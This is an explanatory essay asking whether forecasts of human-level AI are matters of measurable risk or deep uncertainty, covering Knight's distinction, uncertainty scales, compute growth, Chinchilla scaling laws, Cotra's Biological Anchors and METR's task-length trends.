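# Are AI timelines a matter of risk or of deep uncertainty?

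## Levels of uncertainty and what an AI timeline question asks

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The milestone may be fairly narrow, such as AI that can take over software engineering at a leading AI company, or broad, such as AI that does every job better and more cheaply than people. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters publish timelines, and other people use them to plan. For example, a ministry that expects human-level AI in two years will write different rules from one that expects it in thirty.

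Most timelines are given as probabilities, such as a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by a certain year. How much such a number means depends on the kind of uncertainty behind it. People can put a probability on both a house fire and a world war by 2060, but insurers price the chance of a fire every day, while nobody knows how to price the chance of the war. Economists and policy analysts have spent a century classifying such cases, and forecasters and their critics now disagree about where AI timelines belong.

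### Knight's distinction

The sorting of uncertainty into levels began when the American economist Knight (1921) asked, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, why firms earn profits if competition pushes prices down to costs. His answer depended on what probability means, and he distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability.

A person can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a fire this way or tell whether a particular building will burn, but can count fires across thousands of buildings, where the share that burns stays fairly steady. Similarly, champagne makers lose a known proportion of bottles to bursting every year, so they can treat the loss as a cost, like wages or glass. Knight's remaining case is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer weighs what can be measured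 and makes an estimate, but too few other decisions are similar enough to calculate a frequency from them.

Knight accepted that the manufacturer will attach a degree of confidence to the estimate, and that this confidence matters because people act on it. But he argued that such a number has the form of a probability without being based on a class of cases. He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that can't. Firms can pool risks and turn them into a fixed cost, so profit comes from bearing uncertainty.

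He thought, however, that counting and estimating differ only in degree, because a person can always assemble a class of "similar" cases by being lax enough about similarity. He also saw that the class can consist of one person's past judgements on all sorts of matters, rather than similar events, and so show how often that person turns out to be right. Anyone who checks a forecaster's calibration today (the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen) is using this second kind of class.

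Later writers widened the measurable category. *Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, reports that the policy analyst E. S. Quade included subjective probabilities as well as frequencies in the tractable kind of uncertainty. Risk in this wider sense covers any case in which people know the possible outcomes and either know their probabilities or agree on them. This matters for AI because there are no earlier arrivals of human-level AI to count, so Knight's strict terms would exclude AI timelines from risk before anyone had looked at the evidence.

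### From two kinds to a scale

Policy analysts found that two categories were too few. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) proposed a scale from complete knowledge to complete ignorance, with three usable levels in between.

Determinism, the top end, means knowing everything precisely. Nobody attains it, though a printed table of sunrise times comes close. Next comes statistical uncertainty, which statistics can describe adequately. Walker and colleagues use the weights of babies as an example. One could compile a precise distribution for every child born in Washington, D.C., in 2000 and still be quite unsure what the distribution for 2020 would look like. They count uncertainty as statistical only if the model describes the phenomenon reasonably well and the data behind it represent the circumstances to which people will apply it. This condition applies to every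 trend line. Where it fails, the uncertainty is deeper and error bars deserve less attention.

The next level is scenario uncertainty. A couple thinking of buying a house beside a proposed railway can list what might happen: the line opens, the government cancels it, or the work stalls for ten years. They can think through each case but have no good basis for assigning odds. Walker and colleagues say this level begins where a continuous range of outcomes with likelihoods is replaced by a set of separate possibilities without likelihoods.

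Doctors in the first days of an unfamiliar illness face recognised ignorance. They do not know how it spreads, so even a list of scenarios would have little basis. Research may resolve some recognised ignorance but not all of it. Total ignorance, at the far end of the scale, means not knowing that one does not know. People can identify examples only in hindsight, such as builders using asbestos before anyone suspected it was harmful. Learning more does not always make people more certain because, as Walker and colleagues point out, new knowledge of a complicated process can reveal uncertainties that nobody had noticed.

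The levels matter because they call for different kinds of plans. Walker and colleagues repeat a comparison between two expeditions. Captain Cook could chart his course around the globe years in advance. Lewis and Clark, crossing a part of western America they had no map of, knew they would meet forks in the route but not where or when, so they needed a plan they could change on the way.

Later versions of the scale use numbered levels, but the numbering differs. In 2013, Walker and colleagues placed five levels between the two extremes. A 2019 handbook edited by Vincent Marchau and colleagues has four levels and splits the last in two. The table shows how their levels correspond.

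| Term | 2003 scale | 2013 scale | 2019 scale | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Statistical uncertainty | Level 2: futures with probabilities | Level 2: futures with probabilities | Fire insurance |
| Scenario uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Level 3: futures ranked by likelihood, without probabilities | Level 3: a few plausible futures | A house beside a proposed railway |
| Deep uncertainty | Recognised ignorance | Level 4: many futures, unranked; level 5: unknown future | Level 4: many plausible futures, or an unknown one | An unfamiliar illness in its first days |

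Level 1 in both numbered versions is a future clear enough that nobody bothers to measure the uncertainty. The fit is rough at the other levels. Level 4 in the 2013 version resembles scenario uncertainty in that it still allows a list of futures, but they can't be ranked because the mechanism is unknown or the decision makers disagree, which are marks of deep uncertainty.

### Deep uncertainty and three tests

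*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the models that relate the driving forces in a system, the probability distributions for its key variables, and how to weigh and value the outcomes. Because disagreement is enough, a question remains deeply uncertain even when an expert has a confident model, as long as equally informed colleagues reject that model.

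The part about values needs adapting before it fits a question about dates. How much people would welcome or dread human-level AI affects what they should do about its arrival, but it affects the date only so far as it leads them to speed up or slow down the work. A timeline needs a settled outcome, one that either has or has not happened by a given day. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, an article on water planning, has a variant definition that helps because it adds disagreement over the system's boundaries and over which outcomes are of interest. According to the article, the parties in the worst planning problems disagree about how to formulate the problem itself. Walker and colleagues describe the same difficulty as context uncertainty, in which an ambiguous formulation leads analysts to answer the wrong question.

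For any timeline question, then, one can ask:

1. Do informed people agree on what would count as the event?
2. Do they agree on a model of what brings it about?
3. Do they agree on the probabilities?

When a city is building a tram line, people might disagree about whether "open" means the first passenger on any stretch or a service along the whole route, but a sentence in the question can settle that. Everyone broadly agrees that the line needs money, construction and safety checks, and the record of other tram lines gives odds of delay that most engineers would accept. The opening date is therefore a matter of risk, even if it is uncertain by several years. The question of when the city will "stop depending on cars" is unclear from the start, because two people who answer 2035 and 2060 may have different outcomes in mind.

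People face scenario uncertainty when they agree on the event and roughly on what drives it, but not on the odds. They face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on a model of what drives the event, and any agreement on a number would then be a coincidence. There is no single date to discuss unless they agree on the event.

Question writers sometimes work around the event test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It then asked the panellists for the probability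 that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. The vote gives the question a definite answer, but it also means that the panellists are forecasting one another's judgement as well as the technology.

Agreement comes in degrees and does not guarantee truth. Walker and colleagues cite the American mortgage crisis of 2007, which some people had forecast, though most people did not expect the chain of bank failures and global recession that followed. The three tests sort questions by what informed people can agree on, but only a track record gives evidence of whether their answers are right.

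### How to read a timeline forecast

Newspapers tend to report a timeline as a single year, but forecasters usually have in mind a distribution, which spreads probability over many years. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, calls one milestone the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecast for this milestone assigns some probability to 2027, some to 2028 and so on, perhaps with a remainder for "never".

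A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of happening. A median of 2030 leaves a 50% chance that it happens later or never, so it is a weaker claim than "I expect it in 2030". It is also one person's estimate at a particular time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moving from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months.

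An 80% interval for the arrival of AI leaves a 10% chance that it arrives before the interval begins and a 10% chance that it arrives after the interval ends. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about eight in ten such intervals will contain the true date. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that the forecaster included, so someone who is unsure about the growth of computing power but never questions the underlying model will publish too narrow a range.

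Timeline distributions usually have a long tail towards later years, partly because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but can be almost arbitrarily late. Errors in the expected speed of progress also have uneven effects, since a ten-year wait shrinks to five years if progress is twice as fast as expected but grows to twenty if it is half as fast. In reply to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project gave another reason, which is that the further ahead it projects, the more slowly it expects computing power and the human workforce to grow, and this spreads the probability over more years. It expected another year of data to narrow its uncertainty on average, though the uncertainty might widen if the data pointed to later dates.

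A consequence of the lean is that the single most likely year comes before the median. Suppose a forecaster, writing on 1 January 2027, has a median wait of six years, and suppose the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9 (a lognormal distribution). Write m for the median wait and σ for the standard deviation. The standard formulas give:

- **Peak:** m × e^(−σ²), or about 2.7 years, which is September 2029.
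- **Median:** m, or six years, which is January 2033.
- **Mean:** m × e^(σ²/2), or about 9 years, which is the start of 2036.
- **80% interval:** m × e^(±1.28σ), or from 1.9 to 19 years, which is late 2028 to the start of 2046.

Only about 18% of the probability lies before the peak. This forecaster could truthfully call 2029 the most likely time and also bet more than four to one against an arrival before September 2029. A reader who hears only one statement will get the wrong idea.

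This happened with the well-known forecast "AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, in which AI passes human researchers in 2027. A note that the authors added in November 2025, reproduced on the web page *AI Forecasting*, explains that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Two months later, the group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which describes substantial errors in press articles about its forecasts. The phrase "as soon as" in headlines can also mislead. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", which describes the early edge of a distribution and is compatible with a much later median.

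Some forecasts are also conditional. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This distribution leans towards later dates, with eleven years between the 25% and 50% points and fifteen between the 50% and 75% points. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%), and the median falls in the late 2050s. These unconditional figures are approximate because each input is a median across many people, and no single panellist need hold all of them.

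A wide probability distribution differs from deep uncertainty. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends a broad spread over dates, and everyone could in principle adopt the same one. That would be a case of risk, even though any guess at the exact year would very likely be wrong. Two camps with different models and narrow ranges ten years apart would be in deep uncertainty, even if every individual in them felt sure.

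By late 2026 the published forecasts lay more than two decades apart. In the AI Futures Project's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would follow before 2028. Ord's median for transformative AI, which he takes to include at least a doubling of scientific progress, was 2038 according to Wiblin's summary of an August interview, although he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed in May, the median expert put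 the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%, after multiplying the conditional forecast by the probability of its condition. The survey closed six months before the AI Futures Project's update, and the milestones differ. The institute's AGI has to be on sale and affordable, which makes it harder to reach, but it has to match only very good professionals on most of their tasks, which makes it easier. Some of the gap therefore comes from timing and wording, but the medians alone do not show how much.

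## The case that compute trends and scaling laws make dates forecastable

Forecasters whose dates for human-level AI differ by decades can still agree on much of what has driven AI progress since 2020. Developers have trained larger models on more data with more computing power, and the models have improved at a fairly regular pace. If computing power keeps growing at a known rate, and someone can estimate how much a milestone requires, a simple calculation gives the date. Forecasting AI would then resemble forecasting the tram line, where people share a model of what causes the event and disagree only about the numbers in it.

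### How fast compute has grown

Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, is much easier to count than talent or ideas. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year. GPT-3, OpenAI's best model in 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, well over a thousand times as much.

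Most of the growth comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips. The cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year as the year before. Together, these multiply to growth of a little over fivefold a year. Companies were still increasing their spending in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

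Forecasters can also partly predict the next couple of years of compute growth by watching construction sites, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Forecasters of most other technologies have nothing as easy to observe. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site, for example, to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest known data centre by January 2028.

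### What the extra compute buys

More compute would say little about dates if its effects were erratic. The evidence that they are regular comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for a model's prediction error. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how little probability it gave, on average, to the token that really came next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their losses:

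L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, since even a perfect predictor can't know how every sentence will continue. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because the training text is finite. A and B set the size of these added losses, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the training text grow.

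Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of data takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion as the budget increases. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on far less data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

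The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Two years later Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed much of the data from a graph in the original paper and found that these constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The form of the law still held, and the new constants agree better with the original paper's advice. For Chinchilla's budget they imply roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published constants imply several times as many. This counts in favour of the view that dates are forecastable, because researchers could use data to settle a disagreement about a number.

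With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 0.16 is avoidable. A tenfold increase in compute, split evenly between model size and training data, lowers the loss to 1.92 and the avoidable part to 0.10. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss.

Researchers also find algorithms that get the same performance from less compute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a framework by Tom Davidson that treats such discoveries as extra hardware. If one FLOP with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, the effective compute is ten times the physical amount. Forecasters can then put hardware, spending and algorithmic progress on a single scale.

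### Biological Anchors: how much is enough?

Forecasting a date from compute growth also requires an estimate of how much compute the milestone takes. The best-known estimate is in Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report for Open Philanthropy, which she released for comment with the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She used the human brain as a guide because it shows that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation.

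Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, set out the steps in a summary beneath the post. Cotra estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP per second, with a median of 10^15. She raised the median to 10^16 for an artificial system, on the guess that the algorithms of 2020 were less efficient than evolution's. A neural network running at that rate would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the scaling laws of the time implied that it would need about 10^13 pieces of training data. (Hoffmann and colleagues' later result implies more data for a network of that size.)

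The length of each piece of data is harder to estimate. A model that predicts the next word learns immediately whether it was right, but one that is learning to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone could tell whether a change in approach had helped. Cotra called this length the effective horizon length and let it range from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, of the model's experience. Multiplying 10^16 FLOP per second by 10^13 pieces of data gives 10^29 FLOP for every second of horizon, and Cotra's full distributions centre on about ten times that.

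She used three ranges of horizon as separate anchors and added three more. The lifetime anchor is the calculation that a brain does between birth and age 32, adjusted upwards because engineers usually do worse than nature. The genome anchor gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but assumes that each piece of training data takes years. The evolution anchor adds up the calculation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Epoch AI published a guide to the report with these medians:

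| Anchor | Median compute required, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon (up to 1,000 seconds) | 10^32 FLOP | 15–20% |
| Genome | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon (up to a million seconds) | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon (up to a billion seconds) | 10^37 FLOP | 15–20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

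Shah's summary gives the short horizon 20% and the long one 15%, while Epoch AI's guide reverses the two figures, so the total is 35% in both.

The weights are Cotra's judgement of how likely each anchor is to describe the working route that needs the least compute. They matter for the question of risk or deep uncertainty because the anchors are rival models, and two people who believe in different ones disagree about what would cause the event. Cotra used the weights to combine the anchors into a single probability distribution, but other experts need not accept those weights. Shah mostly accepted them, dropping the genome anchor and making a few other changes, and got a median of about 2055.

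Cotra then estimated how much compute a developer could afford each year. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount required every two to three years. The most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected the improvements in price and algorithms to level off eventually.

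The last step compares the two estimates by calculating, for each year, the probability that a developer could afford the required compute. If that year's budget buys the equivalent of 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, that is easily enough for the lifetime anchor, has about an even chance of being enough for the genome anchor, and is a hundred million times too little for the evolution anchor. The probability came to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, passing 50% in 2052.

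Strictly, 2052 is when somebody could afford the training run. Transformative AI might come later if suitable data proved scarce or research stalled, or earlier if somebody found a cheaper way to build it. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. She thought medians from 2040 to 2080 were plausible.

### How the forecast has fared

Nobody can score the 2050 median yet, but Cotra soon abandoned it. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, according to the research group Convergence Analysis. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century.

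Alexander traces the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the true figure was about three. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Together, her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Figures from Epoch AI, which John Crox compiled in 2025 from past data and companies' plans, put the growth at 10.7-fold.

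Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown (2020), which found that matching the performance of a well-known 2012 program took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on that target directly, and she warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the simple gains.

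When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's, it gave a date of 2030. A rough calculation with Cotra's own anchors gives a similar date. Her medium-horizon anchor is about eleven and a half factors of ten above the 2020 level of 10^23 FLOP. At 10.7-fold growth a year, compute reaches the anchor in eleven years, in 2031. At 3.6-fold growth a year, it takes about 21 years, and Cotra's date was later still because she expected growth to slow after 2025.

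Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting, since correcting one input in a 2020 model would have brought it close to what many forecasters now believe, though he allows that the anchors may have averaged out well by luck. The match with current opinion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the events that moved the inputs also moved the opinions. The better test is whether Cotra's distribution allowed for such a large error, and it mostly did not. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research pointed out that the model should have used ranges instead of fixed values for important variables, such as the rate at which algorithms improve. As a result, the published distribution reflected Cotra's uncertainty about the compute required but much less of her uncertainty about growth.

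### How growth turns ignorance into years

Growth matters so much because it determines how much a disagreement about the compute requirement changes the forecast date. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by 1/log₁₀(g) years. Suppose two experts' estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI differ by a factor of a million, or six factors of ten. If compute grows fivefold each year, each factor of ten adds about 1.4 years, so their dates are less than nine years apart.

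| Annual growth | What grows at this rate | Delay per factor of ten | Gap for six factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | Effective compute, in Crox's figures | 1.0 years | 6 years |
| 5-fold | Training compute since 2020 | 1.4 years | 9 years |
| 2.5-fold | Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.5-fold | Chip performance per dollar | 5.7 years | 34 years |

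The best argument that dates are forecastable may be that experts don't have to agree on how the brain works, or which anchor is right, as long as compute is growing fast enough to pass all the plausible requirements within a few years. Even the gap of 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors would take less than 19 years to cross if compute grew fivefold a year.

It also shows that the argument depends on training budgets continuing to grow. If they stopped growing, training compute would increase only as chips improved, by about 1.5-fold a year, and the same two experts' forecasts would be 34 years apart without either having changed their mind about AI. Some slowing is quite possible. The leading labs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects that they may have much less room to do so within a few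 years. Training runs have also been getting longer, but Epoch AI expects that extending them further will stop being worthwhile around 2027.

If compute growth slowed partway through, the forecast would be lopsided. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the compute requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next six factors of ten, and that compute grows fivefold a year for four years and 1.5-fold a year after that. The four fast years cover about 2.8 factors of ten, so the chance of AI arriving by the start of 2031 is 47%. Covering the rest takes another 18 years. A forecaster could therefore reasonably think that AI will come either quite soon or much later, and the median would be a poor guide to both cases.

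### From error on text to useful work

The main objection is that a scaling law can predict the loss of a model that nobody has built yet, but not whether the model will be able to find a fault in a program or plan an experiment, which is what people want to know. Loss and ability are clearly related, since Chinchilla had both a lower loss than Gopher and better test results. But a timeline also requires knowing which loss goes with which ability, and scaling laws don't provide that.

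The relation between training compute and capability can also change. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, on which the best ordinary language models gained about 6 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After that, the best score rose by 14 points a year. Training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so its growth rate alone gave no reason to expect the change.

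Epoch AI's Direct Approach tries to get from loss to ability without using the brain. It starts from a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model can presumably do the work that goes into writing them. The avoidable part of the loss, L − E, measures how much evidence an ideal judge gains from each token, so the number of tokens that the judge needs is about:

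ln(required odds) / (L − E)

An ideal judge would need only about 30 tokens to recognise Chinchilla's writing at odds of 99 to 1. For a model to write a 10,000-token paper without being recognised at those odds, its avoidable loss would have to be about 340 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Under the corrected scaling law, that would take roughly 10^38 FLOP with the same algorithms.

Human judges are less discerning than the ideal judge. If an expert needs ten times as much text, the requirement falls to around 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This one assumption about the judge changes the estimate by more than five orders of magnitude, or eight years if compute grows fivefold a year. The approach also assumes that a model that writes like a scientist can do what a scientist does, including the work that never appears in the paper. That assumption is easier to state than the comparison with the brain that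 it replaces, but it is still hard to check.

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy in 2021, accepted much of this kind of criticism. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that Cotra's model treats compute as the only major obstacle and that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one giant training run of the kind it describes. He contrasts the model, which leaves out factors that everyone knows will matter, with climate models, which try to include every major factor and so arrive at a best guess for a particular temperature.

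Karnofsky thinks Cotra's report can still set limits. On its figures, by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run that anyone has thought necessary, and they would have had about 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore find it at least mildly surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by then. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all of animal evolution used. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* uses the same reading to answer the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had attacked the whole method. It argues that most of the attack concerned assumptions about how transformative AI would arise that the report did not make.

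Karnofsky attached probabilities to these limits in 2021, along with the range outside which he would find another person's estimate hard to understand:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Karnofsky's forecasts in *AI Timelines* combine the model's output with his own judgment. He read Cotra's report as giving about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, but lowered this to two in three because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

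The reply works better for late dates than for early ones. Unexpected discoveries, such as reasoning models, usually bring AI forward, so only a lasting obstacle or a long slowdown would undermine a claim that AI will probably have arrived by 2060. The anchors are a much weaker guide to early dates, because someone may find a route to AI that needs far less compute than any of the likelier ones. In 2021 Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2036. Five years later, the AI Futures Project's forecasts of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 were already on both sides of 50%.

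## The case that task length and coding speed-up make dates forecastable

Forecasters who use scaling laws still have to guess what a model will be able to do. Since 2025, many have avoided this problem by measuring how much useful work AI can do and extending the trend. They mostly do this for software engineering, where a computer can check the results and where AI companies would benefit first. Their milestone is usually the Automated Coder, which is narrower than Cotra's transformative AI and should be easier to date.

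### Measuring tasks by human time

The most widely used measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time each takes a skilled person. Most AI tests give a percentage score instead, and 60% on an easy test can't be compared with 40% on a hard one.

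The researchers collected 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Finding a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and it takes eight hours to make a program for testing share trades run thirty times faster. Professionals with an average of five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that suits numbers differing by large multiples. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the length.

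Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the task's length. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. The bracket is zero when t equals h, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

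OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long, so making a task five times longer divides the odds of success by four. If that pattern holds at other lengths, o3 would succeed at 80% of 22-minute tasks, 36% of tasks lasting almost four hours and 12% of tasks lasting 18 hours.

A horizon describes how hard a task is, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes much faster than a person would. An AI's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of running measurements, reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of two and a quarter hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

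### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and found that a straight line fitted well. The horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, about how long a new employee takes to become useful. The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That is narrow for an AI forecast, but it covers only measurement noise and some choices of method. They thought most of the uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resembled real work. They also noticed that the models of 2024 and 2025 had improved faster than the long-term trend. If that pace continued, the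 date would probably fall in 2027.

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. METR concluded that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

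METR's newest measurements came out on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, two more doublings would take a 40-hour horizon to nearly a working month around the middle of 2027.

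| Measurement | Doubling time | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.8 years |
| Larger set, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.4 years |
| Larger set, since 2024 | 89 days | 1.6 years |
| November 2026, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 2.0 years |

### Limits of the task set

The models have improved so quickly that METR has struggled to find tasks hard enough for them. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. In May, METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR had also timed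 people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set.

Errors of this sort affect the horizon more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a forecast by about five months at the recent pace. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

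Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with length elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so models crossed the easy stretch just as the trend seemed to speed up. This can't fully explain the apparent speed-up, because Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every three to four months on the harder part of the scale.

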